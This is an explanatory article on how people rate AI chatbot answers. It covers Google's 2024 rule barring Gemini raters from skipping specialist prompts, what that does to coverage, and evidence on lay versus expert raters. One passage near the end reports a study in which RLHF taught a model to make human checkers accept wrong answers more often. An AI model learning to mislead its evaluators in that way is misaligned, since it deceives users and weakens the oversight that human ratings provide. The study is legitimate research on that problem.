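# Rater opt-outs and coverage of specialist prompts in human evaluation of AI models

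## How people rate AI answers, and the dispute over skipping

In human evaluation of an AI model, people called raters read the model's answers and judge how good they are. Developers rely on it when a computer has no answer key to check against, as with a summary, a piece of advice or an explanation of a contract clause. Raters often work for outside contractors, and many are generalist raters, hired for general language and reasoning skills rather than knowledge of any one field.

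The prompts, the questions and requests that users type into the model, come from every field. Anyone can judge a birthday poem, but some prompts are specialist prompts, whose answers only people trained in a particular field can judge correct or incorrect. One example is a question about drug doses for a patient with failing kidneys. An evaluation that includes specialist prompts needs a rule for what generalist raters do when they get one. In December 2024, a change to Google's rule for raters of Gemini, its AI assistant, became public, and some raters objected.

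### From prompts to a score

An evaluator begins with a target population, the full set of prompts the score should apply to. For a chatbot, that might be every English-language request from one month of use. Millions of conversations are too many to rate, so the evaluator samples prompts, runs the model on each one and shows raters the answers.

Raters usually either score a single answer or compare two. When scoring, they use a separate scale for each of several dimensions, such as truthfulness (whether the claims are correct), instruction following (whether the answer has the length, format and language the user asked for) and style (whether it is clear and well laid out). When comparing, they see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one or declare a tie. Careful evaluators hide the models' names and shuffle which answer appears on the left, because raters can favour a familiar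 name or a position on the screen.

Evaluators average the scaled ratings over the sample to get a score. From side-by-side choices, they calculate a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters judge one model's answer better, commonly counting a tie as half a win. If several raters see the same prompt, evaluators can first combine their ratings into one result, so that a prompt with five ratings does not count five times as much as a prompt with one.

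Google's programme for rating search results is older than today's chatbots, and unusually much is public about how it works. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) describes a workforce that Google put at about 16,000 people in 2023, all employed by outside vendors. Before they start, raters read a long manual and take a test on it. A rater receives a query and a location and scores the results on two scales. Page Quality runs from Lowest to Highest and covers how well a page achieves its purpose and how trustworthy it is. Needs Met runs from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets and covers how well the result serves the person searching, so an excellent page can still score low on Needs Met if it answers the wrong question. Google also ran 124,942 side-by-side experiments in 2023, in which raters compared results with and without a proposed change.

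In October 2023, Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, explained to a federal court how Google pools ratings. Google combines the ratings of individual results into a score for each query, then averages those scores across a sample of queries to get a number between 0 and 100, which it calls information satisfaction. Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower this number by about half a point. Even a drastic change barely moves the average if it affects only a small part of a broad sample. The same is true for chatbots. If 10 prompts in a sample of 1,000 concern cardiology, winning all ten instead of losing all ten raises the overall win rate by only one percentage point.

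The analogy with search is limited for specialist prompts. A search rater who knows no medicine can still look up the reputation of a page's site and author, as the manual requires, but a chatbot's answer has no publisher to look up. Unless the answer cites its sources, the rater has only the text to judge by.

A hypothetical evaluation shows how skipping specialist prompts can distort a result. Two chatbots, A and B, answer the same 1,000 prompts, of which 800 are everyday requests and 200 are specialist prompts. Suppose that raters competent in each prompt's field would prefer A's answer on 480 of the everyday prompts and 80 of the specialist ones, with no ties. A's win rate would be (480 + 80) / 1,000, or 56 percent. Now suppose that the raters are generalists who skip, or opt out of, every specialist prompt, returning it unrated. The win rate becomes 480 / 800, or 60 percent. Every submitted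 rating is sound, but the result overstates A's performance on the population of prompts that the evaluator set out to describe.

### Ratings that measure and ratings that train

A developer can use ratings to measure a model or to train it. When measuring, the developer uses the ratings to judge whether a new version of the model is better than the old one or a competitor's. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the developer fits a second model to predict which answers raters prefer, then adjusts the chatbot until it produces answers that the second model scores highly.

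In measurement, an uninformed rating makes the score less accurate but doesn't change the model. In training, it can push the model towards whatever persuaded the rater, which may have been a confident tone. When a rater skips a training prompt, the developer loses one example, but training data doesn't have to match what users ask. A measurement sample does, so each skipped prompt leaves a gap, and if the gaps are concentrated in medicine and law, the score no longer covers those fields.

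Outsiders can't easily tell the two uses apart, partly because the same people do both kinds of work. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) follows Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher who worked on Google's AI products for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. He graded answers, rewrote them, and drafted detailed instructions that Google used in training. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that thousands of contractors help improve OpenAI's models, and that several lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

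The clearest documents again concern Google Search. On a help page, Google writes that it uses raters' responses to evaluate changes and that they "don't directly impact how our search results are ranked." In September 2025, however, Search Engine Roundtable reported from a court document that Google trains one of its ranking models, RankEmbed BERT, on 70 days of search logs and scores from human raters. Judge Amit Mehta's antitrust ruling of 2 September 2025 requires Google to share training data with qualified competitors, and PPC Land lists the raters' scores among those data. The help page and the court document are compatible if "directly" means only that no single rating changes a page's rank, since the ratings together help train a model that affects ranking. These documents don't establish what Google does with ratings of Gemini's answers, but they are a reason to read similar assurances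 about Gemini closely.

### The rule change at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, employs people to rate and improve the output of Gemini and other Google AI products. Fraizer put the number at about 1,400 in May 2025, down from 1,800 in January. Some are generalist raters. Others, called "super raters", do the same kind of work for slightly higher pay, usually because they hold a master's degree or a doctorate. Goreja (2025), relaying reporting by WIRED, says they include writers, teachers and people from creative fields.

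A specialist rater is someone whose knowledge of the prompt's field the evaluator has checked, and a super rater may not be one. For example, a teacher with a master's in education is still a layperson when the prompt is about heart valves.

The technology news site TechCrunch reported the change in December 2024 after seeing GlobalLogic's internal guidance and some internal correspondence. The other outlets that covered it took the wording of the rule from TechCrunch. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the earlier guidelines included an explicit instruction for raters who lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)": "please skip this task." Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background who could previously skip a niche cardiology question.

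The new guidelines reversed this. They stated, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge," and instructed raters to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field. Raters could still skip a task only if it was missing information, such as the full prompt or the full answer, or if it contained harmful content that they could evaluate only after signing special consent forms. This was a rule of mandatory rating, since lack of expertise no longer justified skipping a prompt. The note is a flag, a mark attached to a rating that records what the rater could not judge.

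In internal messages about the change, one contractor said they had thought the point of skipping was "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better." The objection is reasonable, but it assumes that skipped questions go to better-qualified raters. If the platform passes a skipped cardiology question to a rater who knows cardiology, the skip improves the evaluation. If the question returns to a queue of generalists or is dropped, the skip only removes cardiology from the sample. Neither Engadget nor Techzine reports what happened to skipped questions at GlobalLogic under the old rule, so it is unclear whether the contractors lost a working referral system or only the right to decline.

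Techzine also mentions contractors who had to rate highly technical answers about rare diseases without any background in the subject. Similar complaints extend well beyond one vendor. In a survey of 160 data workers in the United States for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87 percent said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. AWU-CWA is a union that organises these workers, so it has an interest in the result. Inadequate training can also mean poor instructions just as easily as a lack of subject knowledge.

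No report of a later change to the rule has turned up. Fraizer's article, published five months after TechCrunch's, covers pay, layoffs and the union drive at GlobalLogic but does not mention skipping. Goreja reports that more than 200 contract workers on Google's AI products lost their jobs in further layoffs in August 2025, and that GlobalLogic was the most affected firm. It is unclear whether the remaining workers are still under the December 2024 wording.

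### Google's reply

Techzine recorded no response from Google, but by 19 December the company had sent TechCrunch a statement from a spokesperson, Shira McNamara. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) printed the statement, and Engadget received a nearly identical one. McNamara said that raters look at more than content and "also provide valuable feedback on style, format, and other factors." She also said that their ratings do not directly affect Google's algorithms but, in aggregate, help the company measure how well its systems are working.

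A spokesperson also told Engadget that the new wording would not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters would rate only the parts they understood, which might include formatting. The company pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week, which tests whether an answer is accurate with respect to material supplied with the prompt. When a user asks about a rare disease without supplying a document, that benchmark is a poor substitute for a rater who knows the disease.

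The point about style and format is stronger, though it depends on the form that raters fill in. If the form has separate scales for truthfulness, instruction following and style, and raters may leave truthfulness blank, someone with no medical training can still report that an answer ignored a request for a short list. Google would have lost that information under the old rule. In a side-by-side comparison, the rater has to choose A or B, and the choice counts as much as a cardiologist's unless somebody acts on the rater's note. It isn't clear from the coverage in Engadget, Android Authority and Techzine which kind of form GlobalLogic's raters used, or what Google did with the notes. The usefulness of the ratings depends mostly on how the notes were handled. An analyst who sets aside the flagged truthfulness ratings keeps the formatting feedback and loses little, while one who averages everything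 together mixes guesses into the score.

The argument that ratings are used in aggregate needs more scrutiny than it received at the time. Averaging many ratings cancels errors that scatter in both directions, but not an error that most raters share. If laypeople tend to prefer the more fluent of two medical answers, a precise average of a thousand ratings will still favor that answer, even if it is less accurate. How often laypeople make this error is an empirical question, and it depends on what they are judging. Aggregated ratings can also do harm without entering the training data, because they shape the product when they inform decisions about which version to release. Rijo notes that, by Google's own count, its side-by-side experiments in Search and its other tests led to 4,781 launches in 2023.

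The contractor and Google were largely talking about different aspects of the same answer. The contractor worried about truthfulness, which generalist raters are least able to judge on specialist prompts, while Google's defence was based on style and format, which those raters may judge perfectly well.

### Three policies

An evaluator can handle specialist prompts in three basic ways. The first is to let raters skip prompts they cannot judge. This lowers coverage (the share of prompts that received a usable rating), which drops to 80 percent in the example of A and B if nobody picks up the 200 specialist prompts. The second is to require a rating on every prompt and have raters flag the ones they could not judge, as Google did in December 2024. This produces a rating for all 1,000 prompts, but it is unclear how useful the flagged ratings are. The third is to send specialist prompts only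 to specialist raters. Brokers such as Mercor and Surge now recruit them among lawyers, coders and bankers, as Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes, but finding enough of them for every field in the sample is expensive and slow.

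## Deciding what the score should cover

The right choice among these policies depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B. The evaluator might claim that users prefer A's answers, that A's answers are more often correct, or that A is the better model for medical questions. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim drawn from it, so the same win rate can be valid for one of these claims and nearly worthless for another. A rater's decision to skip a prompt may likewise weaken the support for only some of these claims.

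### Liked, correct, or good at medicine

To claim that users like a model's answers, an evaluator needs overall preference ratings from users or people much like them. Lack of expertise is no reason for these raters to skip a prompt, because a patient can be wrong about her heart drug and still know which reply about it she prefers. If laypeople skip the cardiology questions and only cardiologists rate them, the score no longer reflects the preferences of most people who ask such questions.

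*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of who those people are. Scale, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, lets its contributors use the leading models for free and occasionally asks them to choose between two answers. The researchers compared the latest job title on each contributor's résumé with the topics of their prompts. Healthcare professionals sent only 11 percent of the health questions, legal professionals sent under 4 percent of those on law and policy, and technology professionals sent 30 percent of those on technology. Scale's contributors are not a cross-section of the public, but on a platform like theirs, a panel of doctors would be the wrong group to ask which health answers users like.

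Claiming that a model's answers are correct requires truthfulness ratings from people who can check them. Anyone careful with a search engine can do this for everyday prompts, but specialist prompts need specialist raters. When a generalist skips a specialist prompt, no useful truthfulness rating is lost, but the prompt still needs a rater who can judge it.

Preference is a poor measure of correctness. Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer, added a factuality score to its rankings in July 2026. Its system breaks answers into single factual claims, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality. After labelling more than two million claims, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's factuality and its popularity with voters. It called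 the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning that one is of little use in predicting the other. Voters generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual. Arena suggests that a long answer packed with facts can look thorough and win the vote even if some of the facts are wrong, while a model that refuses to answer makes no errors but doesn't satisfy voters.

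Arena's method doesn't remove the need for specialist raters, because the agents check claims one at a time and only those that can be verified on the web. An answer about a heart drug could pass on every sentence and still leave out the warning about failing kidneys that a cardiologist would look for first.

The claim that a model is good at medicine or law is the hardest to support. It requires specialist raters, who must judge omissions and reasoning as well as single facts, and enough prompts from that field for a separate result. Generalists' skips matter less here because generalists should not receive these prompts.

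The evaluator must also decide which questions a score for "medicine" should cover. In Scale's data, healthcare professionals sent about 24 percent of the questions on surgery and on treating severe psychiatric disorders, but under 3 percent of those on sleep, fatigue and exercise. A model could do well on the public's questions and badly on the professionals'. *PRBench*, a benchmark for law and finance, covers professional work. For it, 182 people with law degrees, financial analyst charters or at least six years of experience wrote 1,100 tasks inspired by their own work, along with 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. A high score would support a claim about professional work, but it would be much weaker evidence of how well a model helps tenants who ask whether their landlord can keep the deposit.

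### Whose prompts, and in what proportions

The source of the prompts largely determines which population the score describes. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80 percent of conversations, and programming a relatively small share. On Arena, software and IT accounted for about 28 percent of prompts in late 2025. A developer who samples from Arena to predict how ChatGPT's users will react is measuring a population with a much larger share of programmers.

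What a score covers also depends on which products the prompts come from. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans, and the company warns that the figures understate workplace and educational use because they exclude its enterprise and education products and Codex, its coding tool. One would expect many specialist prompts in workplace use, so an evaluator who samples only consumer chats has probably reduced their share before raters skip any.

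Even when the prompts are fixed, the evaluator can weight them in different ways. *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, published in November 2025 by LMArena, as the site was then called, includes a ranking in which each of the eight largest occupational fields counts equally, however many prompts it contributed. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in that ranking. On the prompts that LMArena labelled "expert", it came fourth, behind three versions of Claude, though some of the margins of error overlapped. Both rankings are valid, but they describe different target populations, so an evaluator who picks between them after seeing the results is also picking which model comes first.

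### Labelling the specialist prompts

To count the specialist prompts that went unrated, each prompt needs a label for its field and another for whether its answer requires training to judge. Field alone is too coarse because questions within a field vary in difficulty. Gu and colleagues labelled prompts by both topic and difficulty. They rated 61 percent of medical professionals' questions in their own field as highly difficult, and 51 percent of legal professionals' questions in theirs. The share was much smaller among laypeople's questions about the same fields.

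LMArena uses language models to label prompts. One model is given the prompt without the answers and classifies whether it looks like an expert wrote it. Another assigns the prompt to any number of 23 fields, adapted from the US government's classification of occupations. Leaving out the answers is sensible, because a label that depended on them could change with the models being tested. LMArena acknowledges that its labels are noisier and less strict than hired experts' labels would be.

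The larger difficulty for skip rules is that LMArena's "expert" label describes the person asking rather than the knowledge needed to judge the reply. A daughter who asks in plain words whether two of her father's heart drugs are safe together doesn't sound like an expert, but it takes a pharmacist or a doctor to judge the reply. One of LMArena's examples of a prompt that is hard but not "expert" is a question about how to enforce an adjudication order in India, and few people without training in Indian law could tell a good answer from a bad one. An evaluator can use the same method but have the labelling model classify prompts by whether a careful person with no training in the field could tell if an answer was right.

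Specialists should then check some of the labels, including a random batch of prompts labelled "everyday", because even a small error rate there can mean many missed specialist prompts. If 5 percent of the 800 "everyday" prompts in the evaluation of A and B were really specialist, that would add 40 to the 200 already found.

All of this has to happen before rating starts, because the evaluator needs a list of specialist prompts that doesn't depend on what the raters do. Using the prompts that raters skip would save effort, but it would give an unreliable list. People also skip prompts because they are long, badly written or dull, and an overconfident rater may not skip a cardiology question at all. Defining "specialist" as "skipped" would also make coverage impossible to measure, since the coverage of specialist prompts would be zero by definition.

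### How common they are, and whether they change the ranking

No usage study measures specialist prompts exactly as defined here, and the available figures depend heavily on the definition. LMArena labelled about 5.5 percent of its prompts expert. Its older "hard" label, for prompts that meet at least six of seven criteria such as domain knowledge and technical accuracy, covered about a third. Counting by topic can overstate the share of specialist prompts. The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* describes an OpenAI report in which users ask about symptoms, but also about medical bills and insurance plans. A careful layperson can check the explanation of a bill against the bill, so some of those health messages are not specialist prompts.

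At LMArena's rate, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about 55 expert ones, or two or three per field if they were spread evenly over 23 fields. An evaluator who wants results by field therefore has to sample extra specialist prompts, then give them less weight when computing the overall score.

The extra work may be necessary because models can rank differently on specialist prompts than on everything else, as they did in LMArena's data. The site gives each model a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other. Among the top 30 models, scores ranged over 84 points on expert prompts. Scores spread out more by chance in smaller datasets, so LMArena also drew 20 random samples of general prompts with the same number of votes. The range in those samples averaged 56 points.

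LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, a follow-up with data from 1 December 2025, has a starker example. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, both since replaced by newer models, scored 1460 and 1465 on general prompts but 1545 and 1440 on expert prompts. If the scores follow the usual Elo formula from chess, Claude's 105-point lead on expert prompts means it would win about 65 percent of those comparisons. An evaluation that had lost its specialist prompts would have scored the two models as nearly equal.

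Nobody checked the knowledge of the people who cast these votes. LMArena describes the expert prompts as coming from expert users, but it infers this from the prompts' wording. The expert ranking is good evidence of which answers the people who write such prompts prefer, but weaker evidence of which answers are correct. LMArena reports that the ranking largely agrees with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark built on tasks and annotations from working professionals. However, that comparison covered only a handful of models, and the two lists put GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in opposite orders.

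The rater's profession seems to matter as well as the prompt. Gu and colleagues analysed about 108,000 side-by-side comparisons and found that adding the user's profession to a statistical model improved its predictions of which answer the user would choose, even after accounting for the topic. On coding prompts, software engineers favoured the Claude 4.5 models more than other users did. This suggests that using laypeople instead of professionals could change a score. The test doesn't show how often the two groups would pick different winners, because with that many comparisons even a small effect is statistically significant.

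### Coverage and qualified coverage

An evaluator can calculate coverage for the whole sample or for a single field, and the two can differ widely. Suppose the 200 specialist prompts in the evaluation of A and B are split evenly among ten fields, such as cardiology, tax law and structural engineering. This time the raters answer all the everyday prompts and skip 75 percent of the specialist prompts in each field. They have then rated 850 of the 1,000 prompts, and this overall coverage of 85 percent looks respectable in a summary. But they have rated only 50 of the 200 specialist prompts, or 25 percent, which is 5 in each field.

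A small sample gives an uncertain win rate. The rough 95 percent margin of error for a win rate *p* measured on *n* prompts is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 0.98/√*n* when *p* is near one half. The table applies this to each group of prompts.

| Group | Prompts sampled | Prompts rated | Coverage | Margin with no skips | Margin after skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 1,000 | 850 | 85% | ±3.1 points | ±3.4 points |
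| All specialist prompts | 200 | 50 | 25% | ±7 points | ±14 points |
| One specialist field | 20 | 5 | 25% | ±22 points | ±44 points |

The overall margin hardly changes, so the evaluator can't tell from the headline result that anything is missing. Within a field the margin doubles, and a result that was already weak becomes close to useless. If A wins three of the five cardiology prompts, the formula puts the top of the range above 100 percent, which mainly shows that five prompts are too few for the formula. Even 20 would not have been enough for a claim about cardiology. A margin of 10 points requires about 96 rated prompts in the field, and with three-quarters skipped, the evaluator would have to send out nearly 400. These margins also cover only sampling error, not the bias that skipping can add to the overall score.

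Coverage can also mislead, because a guess counts as a rating. Qualified coverage is the share of prompts rated by someone competent in the prompt's field. Any careful rater qualifies for an everyday prompt, so all 800 everyday prompts in the example count. The 50 specialist ratings may have come from raters who knew the field or from raters who only felt sure. Unless the evaluator has checked, qualified coverage of the specialist prompts could be anywhere from 0 to 25 percent.

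Suppose the evaluator forbids skipping and changes nothing else. Coverage rises to 100 percent. But if none of the raters has training in any of the ten fields, qualified coverage of the specialist prompts is zero, and a team that reports only overall coverage will wrongly think it has solved the problem.

Raising qualified coverage means finding qualified people, and sometimes money and effort aren't enough to recruit as many as needed. Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023), in *Better to Ask in English*, tested how well GPT-3.5 answered health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. The model compared its answers with reference answers by medical experts, and the researchers wanted human medical experts to verify those comparisons. They planned on three experts for each batch of about 50 examples, and recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, Reddit, LinkedIn and mailing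 lists. They found three per batch for English and Spanish, two for Chinese and only one for Hindi.

The study was short of raters in the languages where checking mattered most. On the largest of its three sets of questions, the automated comparison flagged 3 English answers as contradicting the reference, against 14 in Chinese and 47 in Hindi. The researchers had planned to settle disagreements by majority vote, but two raters can tie, and a vote is impossible with only one. The human labels matched the automated ones about 94 percent of the time in English, 78 percent in Chinese and 84 percent in Hindi. An appendix puts the Chinese figure above 90 percent, but the study's own figures for the Chinese batches are 71 and 85 percent. Only one doctor rated each Hindi batch, and a second might have raised or lowered the Hindi figure considerably.

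By the definitions above, the Hindi examples still have full qualified coverage, since a medical expert rated every one. An evaluator who reports qualified coverage should therefore also report how many qualified people rated each prompt, broken down by field and language.

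## What raters without the expertise can and cannot judge

Recruiting specialists is worth the money only if generalists judge specialist prompts noticeably worse. Researchers first measured the difference in web search, where evaluators commonly assign queries to raters at random. Evidence from search and AI answers shows that untrained raters miss things that trained raters notice. It is less clear how often this changes which system is rated higher.

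### Search raters outside their field

*How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (Kinney, Huffman and Zhai, 2008), a Google study, compared generalists with experts on queries about computer programming and biomedicine. The generalists gave shallow, inaccurate ratings. They disagreed about what the queries meant significantly more often than the experts did, and they often seemed to "give up" and check whether the query's words appeared on the page. A rater who only matches words will approve of a forum page that repeats an error message, even if the page doesn't offer the fix the searcher wants.

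Some of these mistakes came from misreading the question. *Examining the Limits of Crowdsourcing for Relevance Assessment*, by Clough, Sanderson and colleagues, summarizes the 2008 experiments and reports that generalists rated more accurately once experts had described what the person searching wanted. A sentence of explanation costs much less than a specialist rater, so it is worth knowing how much of the gap between generalists and specialists it can close.

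Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, measured how much knowing the purpose of a query helps raters judge search results. Paid raters in the United States submitted 23,530 searches from their own Google histories. In six experiments, raters saw two lists of ten results side by side and chose the list they would prefer if they had typed the query. Each query went to its "owner", the rater who had submitted it, and to five other raters. Nothing on the screen showed whose query it was. In five of the experiments, the researchers deliberately made one list worse, so they knew which choice was right on average.

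Owners favoured the better list more strongly in all five, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. The researchers then calculated how many ratings each group would need to show that the better list was better.

| How the weaker list differed | Ratings needed from owners | Ratings needed from others | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's results 42–50 in place of results 12–20 | 19 | 24 | 21% |
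| Two results near the top swapped with two lower ones | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Result 21 inserted among results 12–20 | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
| Results for the same query with its third word missing | 24 | 43 | 44% |

The largest saving makes sense because someone who typed a five-word query knows why each word is there. Strangers apparently noticed two weaker results being moved up to second and third place as easily as the people who wrote the queries did.

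The volunteered queries were not representative of what people search for. They contained about half as many spelling errors as a random sample from Google's US logs, perhaps because raters who looked through their search history picked the corrected version of a search. Many ratings were also missing, and each experiment could use only 39 to 55 percent of its queries.

For specialist prompts, the bigger limitation is that an owner is not a specialist. Someone who looks up whether two drugs interact knows what they want to find out, but can't tell whether the page is right. Owners may have less of an advantage in knowing what a chatbot prompt is for, because these prompts often explain their purpose more fully than a search of two or three words. That explanation still doesn't help a rater check whether the dose in a response is correct.

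Clough and colleagues ran their own test on a specialist collection, the website of the UK National Archives. They took 48 popular queries from its logs and collected the top ten results from two search engines, A and B. The results were rated by 73 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small paid tasks online, and by an archive employee who had two history degrees and had led the development of its search. The workers had a short description of what each searcher wanted, so misreading the query should have been less of a problem than in the Google experiments.

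The crowd and the expert both ranked engine A above engine B, but the crowd saw a smaller difference. The expert judged 81 percent of A's results and 51 percent of B's relevant, a gap of 30 points. The crowd judged 77 percent and 63 percent relevant, a gap of 14 points. On a five-point scale, the crowd rated its satisfaction almost equally for the two engines, at 4.18 for A and 4.08 for B, while the expert gave them 3.90 and 2.60.

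The crowd was good enough for the decision the archive faced, and it cost $43, compared with $106 for the expert. Clough and colleagues doubt that it would be good enough to compare A with an even better engine. On queries about a subject rather than one particular page, the crowd's precision scores for A did not correlate with the expert's. This may be partly because A scored high on most queries, which left little variation to correlate. All of these figures also treat a single expert's judgments as correct, including any personal quirks.

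The workers reported knowing the subjects less well than the expert did, at 3.54 against 4.34 on a five-point scale. But they were nearly as confident in their ratings, at 4.12 against 4.25. A rule that relies on raters to notice their own limits depends on raters being less confident when they know a subject less well.

### When new judges change the ranking

An evaluator can tolerate poor individual ratings if the best system still ranks first. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues tested this in *Relevance assessment* (2008), using searches of the website of CSIRO, Australia's national research organisation. Their "gold" judges were experts in the task who had written the search topics, "silver" judges were experts who had not written topics, and "bronze" judges were not experts and had not written topics. The groups agreed poorly on which pages were relevant. Changing the group also changed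 the systems' scores and rankings, in small but consistent ways.

Two versions of the paper's abstract draw different conclusions from this. The version on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, by Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), calls the test "somewhat robust" to a change of judge and suggests that bronze judges may be able to stand in for experts, with some caution. The version on Microsoft's website calls it "not completely robust" and warns that bronze judges may not be able to stand in. Microsoft's version is probably the published one, since its author list matches the one later papers cite. Both versions say gold judges are preferable.

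According to Clough and colleagues' account of the paper, bronze judges could separate good systems from bad ones but had difficulty telling the best systems apart. Anyone comparing two leading chatbots is also trying to tell apart systems that are among the best.

The next round of CSIRO tests took place at TREC, a series of search evaluations co-sponsored by NIST. No CSIRO staff were available to judge, so the research groups taking part did the judging themselves. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track* (Balog, Thomas and colleagues, 2008) explains that the earlier results had shown that outsiders needed more help. The organisers therefore gave the judges the reply that CSIRO's enquiries staff had sent to each question, with links to any CSIRO pages it cited.

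To see whether the choice of judge mattered, the organisers ranked the competing systems with different sets of judges and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This statistic is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 1. The official ranking scored 0.92 against the alternatives, which means they put about 96 percent of pairs in the same order.

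The comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Of the 67 judged topics, 24 had only one set of judgments, which the organisers reused in every ranking. More importantly, all the judges were outsiders. The comparison shows that one group of well-briefed outsiders can replace another, but not whether CSIRO's own staff would have ranked the systems differently.

The most recent study of this kind has the same limitation. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight academics who study search re-judge a widely used test set from 2019. The academics could use a search engine to read up on unfamiliar subjects, such as medical ones. Their agreement with the original judgments was very low, at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 to 0.49 in three older studies. The two sets of judgments still ranked the search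 systems similarly, with a τ of about 0.90, but some systems fell considerably in the ranking, especially closed commercial language models and systems trained to imitate them.

Careful people can disagree about many individual items and still produce much the same ranking. A specialist's disagreement with a generalist is therefore not enough to show that the generalist distorted the result. The evaluator needs to know whether the generalists' mistakes favour one system.

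### Lay and trained raters on AI answers

GPQA is the best-known demonstration of how little a search engine can help people answer questions outside their field. Rein, Hou and colleagues published this test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry in 2023. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the question's field answered 65 percent correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34 percent correctly, although they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent.

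Choosing among four prepared answers is fairly close to what a rater does. But GPQA's question writers tried to write questthat outsiders couldn't look up, so its 34 percent doesn't estimate how well outsiders would do on ordinary specialist prompts. A careful outsider may be able to answer a question about a well-documented drug in ten minutes with the package leaflet. GPQA mainly shows that time and a search engine are not always enough.

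In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people check a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training made the model better at convincing the checkers but not better at the tasks. The rate at which checkers accepted wrong answers rose by a reported 24.1 percent on questions about long texts and 18.3 percent on programming problems. The checkers had only a few minutes per answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. But it does suggest that a model trained on people's approval can become good at producing the mistakes they overlook.

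Crowd workers may not check answers for errors even when doing so takes no special knowledge. For *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), GPT-4 wrote twelve kinds of answer, some deliberately flawed, to each of 40 general questions. One answer with major errors recommends drinking ten cups of coffee a day to combat stress. When 377 American crowd workers compared answers side by side, answers of about 100 words with several major errors earned a higher Elo score (1025) than correct answers of about 50 words (970). Under the usual Elo formula, the long, wrong answer would win about 58 percent of the time.

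Comparisons by 20 people with master's degrees reversed that order, with scores of 892 for the long, wrong answers and 1029 for the short, correct ones. Wu and Aji call these raters experts, but the raters were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, which were chosen to require no expertise. The difference probably comes from care and general education. It is also less precise than the scores suggest, because this group judged only 200 comparisons.

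*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which lay and trained people rated the same emotional-support replies from GPT-5.6, a current model. The model answered 30 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, replying to each once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Ninety-four American adults each read one post and its three replies, and looked for nine behaviours using a simplified version of the researchers' checklist. Two raters from a university counselling programme independently checked 60 of the 90 replies.

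The behaviours fall into three groups. Soothing means comforting the user, and reframing means offering another way to see the situation. Endorsing means heightening the emotion or taking the user's side on what happened and who is to blame, for example by agreeing that a sister ruined a wedding on purpose. The table compares the majority vote of about three lay raters with the judgement of two trained raters, on cases where the trained raters agreed. The last column gives the trained raters' agreement with each other as a kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

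| Behaviour | Lay raters saw it when present | Lay raters saw none when absent | Agreement between trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that lay people have particular difficulty spotting endorsement. Lay raters missed 12 of 30 cases even though the form included instructions to look for it. With so few cases, though, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent, and the detection rate for reframing falls within that range. The trained raters also agreed with each other much less on endorsement than on the other behaviours, so the concept itself is part of the difficulty.

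The table can also be read as showing a difference in how readily the lay raters said yes, rather than in how well they could judge each behaviour. For someone who guesses, the first two columns add up to about 100 percent, however often the person says yes. For the lay raters, they add up to 145, 147 and 146 percent, so by that measure they told presence from absence about equally well for all three behaviours. But they saw comfort in many replies where the trained raters found none, and they were reluctant to see endorsement.

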